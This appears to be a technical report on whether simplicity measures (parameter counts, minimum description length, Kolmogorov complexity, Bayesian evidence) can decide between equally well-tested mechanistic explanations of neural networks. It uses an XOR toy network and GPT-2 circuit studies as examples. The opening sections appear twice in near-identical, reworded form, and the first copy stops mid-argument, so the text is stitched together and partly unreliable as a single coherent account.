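# Parsimony and description length as criteria for choosing among explanations of a neural network

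## Why one network can have several explanations, and what simplicity is asked to decide

Several incompatible explanations of one neural network can pass every test that anyone applies to them, and researchers often respond by keeping the simplest. Two measures of simplicity are parsimony, which counts the parts or free parameters an explanation posits, and description length, which is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long argued about both, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have more recently adopted them to choose among such explanations. Whether simplicity is a good basis for that choice depends on what the explanations claim and why the tests fail to distinguish them.

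### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers representing pixels or words, passes them through layers of small units called neurons, and produces numbers that someone reads as an answer. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, often replacing negative totals with zero. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, over and over, until the network answers a large set of examples correctly often enough. The values the neurons take on a given input are called activations, and they change with every input.

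Nobody writes the steps a neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe training as finding weights that implement an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Every weight and activation in a trained network can be inspected, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete list of low-level causes doesn't help people understand the principles at work. They want a simpler algorithm that is still true to the network, not a "just-so" story unconnected to how it works.

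A mechanistic explanation is an attempt at such an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry out each step). In its example of a network that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections to which an explanation attributes a behaviour. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network does, including when someone alters the network's parts.

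### How researchers test the claim

The oldest test is ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or overwriting its activation, and checking how the output changes. If an explanation gives a neuron an essential job, the behaviour should suffer without it. The result depends a good deal on how the part is removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and picked out the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the preference, because the neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the question. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the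 network relied on. There was no sign that they held anything about particular capitals, although the zeroing result alone would have suggested a circuit for knowing them.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a part matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what the part does. An ablation can also leave open whether the part is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and other large components for six tasks. They found that ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit.

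Swapping activations is more demanding than zeroing them. In an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of some part. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, the base, with that part forced to its recorded value. The experimenter makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and compares the two answers. The advantage over zeroing is that a neuron is only given values that it takes on some real input. The usual score is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and algorithm agree after the swap, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

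### A tie in a network of five neurons

Exclusive-or is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There is more than one way to write it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The upper line, here called the overlap account, takes every case where A or B is true and removes the case where both are. The lower line, the one-sided account, combines the case where only A is true with the case where only B is true. The two accounts give the same output for all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps.

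This two-layer network is simple enough to check by hand. The first layer has three neurons: *r* = A − B, *s* = B − A and *t* = A + B − 1. The second layer has two: *p* = *r* + *s* + *t* and *q* = *t* − *r* − *s*. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs 1 if *p* − *q* is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

| A, B | *r* | *s* | *t* | *p* | *q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
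| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The one-sided account is based on the first layer, where *r* is "A and not B" and *s* is "B and not A". The overlap account is based on the second, where *p* is "A or B" and *q* is "A and B". The swapping test applies to both. Let the base be (1, 1), on which the network answers 0, and the source (1, 0). On the one-sided account, copying "A and not B" from the source should change the answer to 1. Setting *r* to 1 gives *p* = 2 and *q* = 0, and the network does answer 1. On the overlap account, copying "A and B" from the source should also change the answer to 1. Setting *q* to 0 leaves *p* at 1, and the network again answers 1. Each account's predictions also hold for every other choice of base, source and neuron within that account, so both score a perfect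 1.

A full description of all five neurons would include both accounts, and for a network this small it is the sensible choice. With billions of weights, an explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and leaving out different details produces different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when they are of the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard the two accounts are incompatible. When several incompatible explanations pass the accepted tests, the problem is called non-identifiability. A hand-built example shows only that this can happen, but Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on exclusive-or and similar functions and found large numbers of rival explanations with perfect scores.

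### Ties in language models

The same problem occurs in models that were not built as toys. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task in which the model should prefer "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a sparse set of connections that does the task with every other connection switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two sets combined.

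Chen and colleagues also switched off only the connections of the smaller circuit and left everything else running. Accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit was still in place. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the remaining ones interfere, so we can't yet conclude that GPT-2 contains two spare copies of the same mechanism. The experiment does show that very different sparse circuits can each perform the task perfectly on their own.

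Yavuz reports something similar at the level of single neurons. On two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", overwriting 12 chosen neurons usually made three small models favour the intermediate answer (Simba) over the right one (Scar). In 17 of the 28 questions where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the effect alone. Such pairs were more common where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, so some of them may result more from the model being close to switching answers than from duplicate machinery.

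An account can pass the swapping test and still be false. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. Take a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects correctly, and add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. Suppose a researcher then looks for a mechanism by which the subject's *gender* sets the verb's *number*. If the search may define its variable as a mixture of several neurons, it can choose a direction halfway between the idle gender neuron and whatever really controls the verb. Swapping values along that direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman will change "is" to "are", so the test is positive even though the mechanism does not exist. Sutter and colleagues also found features of this kind in ordinary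 trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

The paper also shows that researchers favor simplicity before they compare finished explanations. The swapping test needs a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. If that rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm, so researchers allow only simple rules, commonly rotations or other linear maps. This restriction did not rule out the parasite features.

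Different choices of variables can also yield different explanations of the same system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small logic circuit that compares two pairs of inputs and then compares the results. They show that it can be translated without loss into a circuit where a single step does all the comparing and the last step copies the outcome. Which of the two looks natural depends on which operations on the system one treats as basic.

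### Likelier to be true, or easier to use

When researchers have no more tests to distinguish between explanations, they often choose the simplest one. They can justify this choice with two different claims, and they do not always say which one they mean.

One claim is that, of two explanations with the same test scores, the simpler is more likely to describe what the network does. If so, the simpler explanation should also do better on tests that nobody has run yet, such as new inputs, new swaps, or a comparison with a mechanism that someone deliberately planted in the network. The other claim is that a short explanation is easier to state, remember, check and apply. That is a good reason to prefer it in a textbook, but not a reason to think it is more likely to be true.

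Even in the five-neuron network, "choose the simplest" has no fixed meaning until someone says what to count. If the rule is to keep the account that needs the fewest neurons, the one-sided account wins. It needs only *r*, *s* and *p*, which still answer all four inputs correctly after *t* and *q* are deleted, while the overlap account needs all five neurons. But the pruned network reaches the right answer on the input (1, 1) differently from the intact one. The intact network switches on *t*, *p* and *q* and subtracts one from one, whereas every neuron in the pruned network stays at zero. If the rule is instead to keep the shorter formula, the overlap account wins, with four logical operators against five. Under either rule, the winner still needs separate evidence that it is the true account.

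*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates underspecification, where many explanations fit because the data are too limited to tell them apart, from overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that would each suffice. For underspecification, the paper recommends narrowing the class of admissible explanations, for example by requiring minimality. Overdetermination calls for interventions that probe the network more thoroughly. This seems right, and it limits what any tie-breaker can do. If two mechanisms are both present, a rule that always keeps only one will be wrong about the network, however well it measures simplicity.

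### The pragmatic position

Some researchers would stop looking for a single true explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as useful models that support prediction, manipulation and control. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that complex systems have no privileged decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and on this view a way of dividing up a network is good if it helps with the purpose at hand. Sharkey and colleagues similarly take understanding to be the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals.

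For a pragmatist, the tie in the small network is harmless. An engineer who wants the answer on (1, 1) to become 1 can switch off *q*, as the overlap account suggests, or force *r* on, as the one-sided account suggests, and either edit works. The pragmatist then uses simplicity to keep explanations easy enough to use, and decides how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in brevity based on the purpose of the explanation.

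I find much of this persuasive as a description of good practice, but it settles less than it seems to.

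## Why one network can have several explanations, and what simplicity is asked to decide

Parsimony and description length are two measures of how simple an explanation is. Parsimony counts the parts or free parameters that the explanation posits. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long argued about both, and researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have more recently adopted them for the narrower task of choosing among explanations of a network. Several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass every test applied to them, and researchers commonly keep the simplest. Whether they should depends on what the explanations claim and why the tests fail to separate them.

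### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent pixels or words, passes them through layers of small units called neurons, and outputs numbers that people read as an answer. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, often "replace anything negative with zero". During training, a program sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes to them until the network answers enough of a large set of examples correctly. The neurons' own values, called activations, change with each input.

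Nobody writes the steps a neural network follows. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe training as finding weights that implement an algorithm, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Every weight and activation in a trained network can be inspected, so in one sense there is nothing left to discover. But as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, a complete list of low-level causes gives people no grasp of the principles at work. They want a simpler algorithm that is still true to the network, not a "just-so" story unconnected to its workings.

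A mechanistic explanation is an attempt at such an algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (the parts of the network that carry out each step). Its example is a network that recognises rectangles: some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks for four right angles. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that, according to an explanation, produces a behaviour. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network does, including when someone alters its parts.

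### How researchers test the claim

The most direct test of an explanation is ablation: removing a part of the network, or overwriting its activation, and checking how the output changes. If an explanation is right that a neuron is essential to a behaviour, removing the neuron should impair that behaviour. The result can depend heavily on the method of removal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons that seemed to matter most. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely moved, because the neurons had nearly the same activation whatever the question. Zeroing them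 had removed a nearly constant input that the rest of the network relied on, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular capital.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an ablation can show that a part matters and still fit several accounts of what the part does. It can also leave open whether the part has any special role in the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of large components for six tasks and found that accuracy on a task fell about as much when they ablated another task's circuit as when they ablated the task's own.

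Swapping activations is more demanding than zeroing them. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of some part. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, the base, with that part set to its recorded value, makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm on paper, and compares the two answers. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching in many papers. Its advantage over zeroing is that it only gives a neuron values that the neuron takes on real inputs. The usual score is the share of base and source pairs on which the network and algorithm agree after the swap, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

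### A tie in a network of five neurons

Exclusive-or is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There is more than one way to write it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The upper line is the overlap account, which takes the cases where A or B is true and removes the one where both are. The lower line is the one-sided account, which combines the case where only A is true with the case where only B is true. The two accounts agree on all four possible inputs but use different intermediate steps.

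The next example is a network with two layers of neurons, simple enough to check by hand. The first layer has three neurons, *r* = A − B, *s* = B − A and *t* = A + B − 1, with negative results replaced by zero. The second layer has two neurons, *p* = *r* + *s* + *t* and *q* = *t* − *r* − *s*, again with negative results replaced by zero. The network outputs 1 if *p* − *q* is above one half, and 0 otherwise.

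| A, B | *r* | *s* | *t* | *p* | *q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The one-sided account is based on the first layer, where *r* is "A and not B" and *s* is "B and not A". The overlap account is based on the second, where *p* is "A or B" and *q* is "A and B". Let the base be (1, 1), on which the network outputs 0, and the source (1, 0). On the one-sided account, copying "A and not B" from the source should change the output to 1. It does, because setting *r* to 1 makes *p* equal 2 and *q* equal 0. On the overlap account, copying "A and B" from the source should also change the output to 1. It does, because setting *q* to 0 leaves *p* at 1. The predictions are also correct for every other choice of base, source and neuron within each account, so both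 accounts score a perfect 1 on the swapping test.

With only five neurons, it is sensible to describe what all of them do and include both stories, so the two need not conflict. That isn't an option for a network with billions of weights, because an explanation has to leave out most of the detail, and leaving out different details produces different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible when they explain the same behaviour and simplify in the same way, but give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, the two accounts are incompatible. When several incompatible explanations pass the accepted tests, the problem is called non-identifiability. A hand-built example shows only that this can happen, but Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on exclusive-or and similar functions and found large numbers of rival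 explanations with perfect scores.

### Ties in language models

The problem also occurs in models that were not built as toys. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task in which the model should prefer "Mary" as the next word after a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a sparse set of connections that does the task with every other connection switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two searches found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both circuits got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two sets combined.

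Chen and colleagues also switched off only the smaller circuit's connections and left the rest of GPT-2 running. Accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit was still in place. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the remaining ones interfere, so we can't conclude that GPT-2 contains two spare copies of the same mechanism. But the experiment does show that very different circuits can fit the description "this sparse circuit performs the task perfectly on its own".

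Yavuz reports something similar at the level of single neurons. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons usually made three small models favour the intermediate answer to a two-step question over the right one. For example, asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model would favour Simba over Scar. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the effect alone. Such pairs were more common where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, so some of these ties may reflect how easily the model's preference could be changed more than any duplicate mechanism.

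An explanation can also pass the swapping test and still be false, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before. A researcher then looks for a mechanism by which the subject's *gender* sets the verb's *number*. If the search can define its variable as a mixture of several neurons, it can choose a direction halfway between the gender neuron and whatever controls the verb. Swapping values along that direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman will change "is" to "are", so the test comes out positive even though the mechanism does not exist. Sutter and colleagues also found features of this kind in ordinary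 trained models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

Their paper also shows that researchers rely on simplicity before they compare finished explanations. The swapping test needs a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. If that rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm, so researchers restrict it, commonly to rotations or other linear maps. That restriction is a preference for simple translations, and the parasite features passed the test even with it in place.

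Different choices of variables can also give different explanations of the same system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small logic circuit that compares two pairs of inputs and then compares the results. The paper shows that this circuit can be translated without loss into one where a single step does all the comparing and the last step only copies the result. Which of the two looks natural depends on which operations on the system one treats as basic.

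### Likelier to be true, or easier to use

When no remaining test can separate the candidate explanations, researchers tend to choose the simplest. That choice can rest on either of two claims, and researchers do not always say which one they mean.

One claim is that, of two explanations with the same test scores, the simpler is more likely to describe what the network does. If so, it should also do better on tests that nobody has run yet, such as new inputs, new swaps, or a comparison with a mechanism that someone deliberately planted in the network. The other claim is that a short explanation is easier to state, remember and apply. That is a good reason to put it in a textbook, but it doesn't make the explanation more likely to be right.

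Which account of the five-neuron network is simpler depends on what we count. If we count neurons, the one-sided account is simpler, because *r*, *s* and *p* still answer all four inputs correctly after *t* and *q* are deleted, while the overlap account needs all five. Yet on the input (1, 1), the intact network switches on *t*, *p* and *q* and subtracts one from one, whereas every neuron in the pruned network stays at zero. The smaller circuit therefore reaches the right answer in a different way from the intact network. If we instead compare the lengths of the formulas, the overlap account is simpler, with four logical operators against five. Under either count, we still need separate evidence that the simpler account is true.

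*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where the data are too thin to tell many explanations apart, from overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that would each suffice. The paper recommends narrowing the class of admissible explanations for underspecification, for example by requiring minimality, and using more thorough interventions for overdetermination. This seems right, because if a network contains two such mechanisms, a tie-breaking rule that always keeps only one will misdescribe the network, however well it measures simplicity.

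### The pragmatic position

Some researchers would drop the search for a single true explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as models that are useful for prediction, manipulation and control. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against the idea that a complex system has one privileged decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. On this view, a way of dividing up a network is good if it helps with the purpose at hand. Sharkey and colleagues similarly adopt a definition of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals.

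For a pragmatist, the tie in the small network is harmless. An engineer who wants to change the network's output on (1, 1) to 1 can switch off *q*, following the overlap account, or force *r* on, following the one-sided account, and either edit works. Pragmatists then use simplicity to keep explanations easy enough to work with, and must decide how much accuracy they can give up, for a given purpose, in return for a given gain in brevity.

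This is reasonable practical advice, but it does not fully settle the matter. The biologist's levels fit inside one another, while the overlap and one-sided accounts compete at the same level, so accepting explanations at many levels does not automatically justify accepting both accounts. Prediction is also one of the pragmatist's goals. Anyone who picks the shorter of two tied explanations and relies on it for untested inputs is assuming that shorter explanations tend to be more accurate, which is most of the claim that they are more likely to be true.

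Judging that bet takes both theory and evidence, but it first requires an agreed measure of simplicity. This report starts with the measures, then covers theoretical arguments that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true and exhaustive searches of networks small enough to list every candidate circuit. For larger networks, the evidence comes from methods that build simplicity in: short codes for activations, splits of the weights into few components, and scores based on proof length or on how much surprise remains after an explanation. Measurements of what training produces bear on whether networks are internally simple. The last topics are tests on models whose mechanism is already known and experiments on people, where a gap between an accurate explanation and an easy one should be most visible.

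## How simplicity is measured: counting parts, counting bits and Bayesian evidence

Researchers who call one explanation of a network simpler than another may be comparing any of several quantities. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three, and a lower value is better on each. The first is parsimony. The second is description length, which they call conciseness and measure for a reader who already knows the background theory. The third is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

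The three measures can rank the same explanations differently when those explanations leave out some of the network's calculations. They agree on one extreme case, the full record of every calculation that the network performs on an input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation. Every network has one, and it is perfectly accurate but compresses nothing.

### Counting parts

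Parsimony is easy to compute once someone has decided what counts as a part, but the result depends on that decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the measure slippery for that reason, and add that a very complex object and a very simple one count the same. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an attention head (a component that moves information between words) has almost 200,000 weights, while a single neuron has about 1,500. Yet a circuit of 12 heads is as parsimonious as a circuit of 12 neurons if each component counts as one part. Grouping parts differently also changes the count, so someone can make an explanation more parsimonious by describing a whole layer as a single step, without learning anything about the network.

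Statisticians more often count free parameters, the numbers adjusted to make a model fit. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) discusses this measure for models that relate brain activity to features of what a person sees or hears. It points out that a linear and a nonlinear model with the same number of parameters count as equally complex, although the nonlinear one can often fit many more patterns. A model that puts weight on only a few features also has the same count as one that puts weight on 500, provided both start from the same list of features.

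Counting parameters also ignores how much information each one holds. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of one weight, which a parameter count would treat the same as a weight of 1.

### From parts to bits

Description length avoids this problem because a number with more digits takes more bits to write down. The number of bits depends on the code, which gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. No string may be the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each message ends. If all *M* possible messages get strings of equal length, each takes log₂ *M* bits, rounded up, so with four possible messages each takes two bits.

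A code can make some messages shorter only by making others longer. For example, four messages could have the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. These lengths suit messages with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the general rule, ignoring rounding, is

length of *x* = −log₂ *P*(*x*).

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald calls this correspondence between code lengths and probabilities the tutorial's most important observation. Every probability distribution gives a code and every code implies a distribution, so choosing a code for explanations is mathematically the same as giving each explanation a probability in advance. A 20-bit explanation has a probability of about one in a million, and each further bit halves that probability. The next section discusses whether these probabilities have anything to do with the chance that an explanation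 is true.

The parties have to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise anyone could assign the string "1" to whatever they observed and call it simple. A code chosen in advance is unlikely to compress data much by luck, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. At most one sequence in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than *k* bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a series of fair coin tosses is below one in a million.

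The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, uses bits to balance simplicity against accuracy. In its earliest form, the two-part code, one chooses the hypothesis *H* that minimises

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data *D* once the hypothesis is known, which equals −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*). The second term shrinks as the hypothesis fits the data better.

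### A two-part code, worked through

Suppose a network takes eight yes/no inputs, which gives 256 possible combinations, and produces a yes/no output. Explanation A takes 20 bits to state and predicts the wrong output for 4 of the combinations. Explanation B takes 70 bits and is never wrong.

A reader who has only the explanation needs a list of corrections to recover what the network does. The list begins with the number of errors, from 0 to 256, which takes 8 bits. It then identifies the inputs where the errors occur. With 4 errors, there are 174,792,640 ways to choose the inputs out of 256, so identifying them takes log₂ 174,792,640 = 27.4 bits. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same rule, under which naming *d* items out of *m* takes a number of bits equal to the logarithm of the number of possible choices. The table gives the total bits for A with different numbers of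 errors, and for B.

| Explanation | Stating it | How many errors | Which inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4 errors | 20 | 8 | 27.4 | 55.4 |
| A, 8 errors | 20 | 8 | 48.5 | 76.5 |
| A, 9 errors | 20 | 8 | 53.3 | 81.3 |
| A, 16 errors | 20 | 8 | 83.1 | 111.1 |
| B, no errors | 70 | 8 | 0 | 78 |

Listing the outputs without an explanation takes 256 bits, so both explanations save a lot. A, with 4 errors, gives the shorter description, and would still do so with 8. If A made 9 or more errors, B's description would be shorter.

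So the two-part code can choose an explanation known to be wrong in places. That is often sensible with measurements, where the misfits may be noise. But this network has no noise, so each of A's four errors is something the network does that A fails to explain. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) respond to this difference in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* by separating the two terms. Because researchers have the network itself, they can first set a minimum level of faithfulness and then take the shortest explanation that reaches it. In the example, A is right on 98.4% of inputs, so it wins if the minimum is 98% but loses to B if the minimum is 99%.

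The amount of data matters too. The example has only 256 possible inputs, but someone studying a language model can generate as many test inputs as they like. With 2,560 inputs and the same error rates, A would make 40 errors and require about 325 bits, against 81 for B. An explanation is stated only once, while the bits needed to specify its errors increase with the number of inputs, so with enough data the more accurate explanation gives the shorter total description, however long the explanation itself is.

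### The length depends on the code

If two explanations make exactly the same predictions, the second term is equal for both, so the choice between them depends only on *L*(*H*), which is the harder term to define. Grünwald argues that the only reasonable code for the data given a hypothesis is the one with lengths −log₂ *P*. The hypotheses themselves have no such natural code, and the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another.

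Changing the basic operators alone can reverse the ranking of the two accounts of the five-neuron network. The overlap account was the shorter formula when the basic operators were "and", "or" and "not". If the only operators are "or" and "and not", the one-sided account, (A and not B) or (B and not A), is shorter, with three operators. The overlap account needs four, because "A and B" has to be written as "A and not (A and not B)".

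Weights raise a similar problem. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the weights, and that the chosen precision affects the balance between the two terms. The notation also matters. Abudy and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 is short (1/10) and the smaller number 0.02234 is long (1117/50,000). In binary notation, 0.1 never ends, whereas 3/32 takes only five digits after the point, so 3/32 is simpler than 1/10 in binary even though 1/10 is simpler as a fraction.

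Their experiments also show that two common measures of a network's simplicity can differ widely. In one, a search procedure started from a 113-bit network that perfectly predicts sequences of matched parentheses, altered it at random and kept the changes that improved its score. When the score included a penalty on length in bits, the search ended with a network of 113 bits. When the score instead included a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, the search ended at 1,140 bits. With neither penalty, only a limit on length, it ended at 353 bits. A penalty on the size of the weights does little to limit the information in them, because small weights can have many digits.

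Even the code for the errors involves choices. In *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023) applied MDL to a network that stores pictures of digits, each 9 by 9 pixels, and retrieves the stored picture closest to a new one. In the simpler of their codes, storing a picture takes 81 bits, one per pixel. If a training picture differs from its closest stored picture, each differing pixel takes 7 bits to locate. Storing an extra picture for a single example therefore shortens the total description only if that example differs from every stored picture in at least 12 pixels. Abudy, Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this code suits randomly flipped pixels but is a poor fit for shifts and rotations. A digit shifted by one column can differ from the stored picture in many pixels, so the code may need many bits for a change that could be described briefly.

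Listing errors this way would change the result of the worked example if A made 7 errors. Locating each error among the 256 inputs would take 8 bits, bringing A's total to 84 bits, which is more than B's 78. The code in the table describes the whole set of errors at once, so A's total would be only 71.6 bits and A would be preferred.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

One way to make the code seem less arbitrary is to allow any pattern that a computer can exploit. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* in a programming language *U* is

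*K*ᵤ(*x*) = the length of the shortest program in *U* that prints *x* and then halts.

The choice of language matters less than one might expect. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant *c*, the same for every *x*, such that

|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s. To prove it, we put an interpreter for language B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for *x* in B. This gives a program in A that prints *x* and is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

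A constant of a few hundred or a few thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but it can matter for explanations, which are supposed to be short. The ranking of two explanations is guaranteed to stay the same in another language only if their lengths differ by more than 2*c*, since one may get longer by *c* while the other gets shorter by *c*. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the gap has to exceed 1,000 bits. Explanations A and B differ by 50, so the theorem does not establish which is simpler. Grünwald raises the same problem for small data samples, where the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax.

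Two-part codes that can express any computable pattern have the same limitation. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the best total lengths under any two such codes differ by at most a constant. It also notes that designers of these codes have considerable freedom, and that the prior over a network's weights determines how description length is measured.

A second drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that it can't be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Researchers therefore use restricted codes whose lengths they can calculate, even though these will miss some patterns. A reasonable precaution is to state the code in advance and check whether the ranking of explanations holds under a few other plausible codes.

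### Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

Bayesian statisticians reach a similar trade-off without mentioning codes. Suppose a hypothesis *H* has adjustable parameters *w*. Its evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values the parameters might have had:

*P*(*D* | *H*) = ∫ *P*(*D* | *w*, *H*) *P*(*w* | *H*) d*w*.

A Bayesian comparison of two hypotheses multiplies each hypothesis's evidence by its prior probability. If the priors are equal, the hypothesis with the higher evidence is more probable.

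Bayesian evidence puts a flexible hypothesis at a disadvantage even when its best fit is excellent. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains why with a diagram of the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to every possible data set. Each hypothesis's probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose one hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over 16 data sets and the other over 1,024, and both include the data set actually observed. The first assigned it a probability of 1/16 and the second 1/1,024, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of 64, or 6 bits.

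When the data leave only a narrow range of good values for a parameter, the integral is roughly a product of two factors. MacKay set this out in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*:

evidence ≈ (probability of the data at the best-fitting value) × (Occam factor).

If all values in a parameter's original range were equally likely beforehand, its Occam factor is the width of the range that remains after seeing the data, divided by the width of the original range. Suppose an explanation includes a threshold above which a neuron responds, and the data narrow the threshold from a range of 10 to a range of 0.1. The Occam factor is 0.1/10 = 1/100, which is a penalty of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

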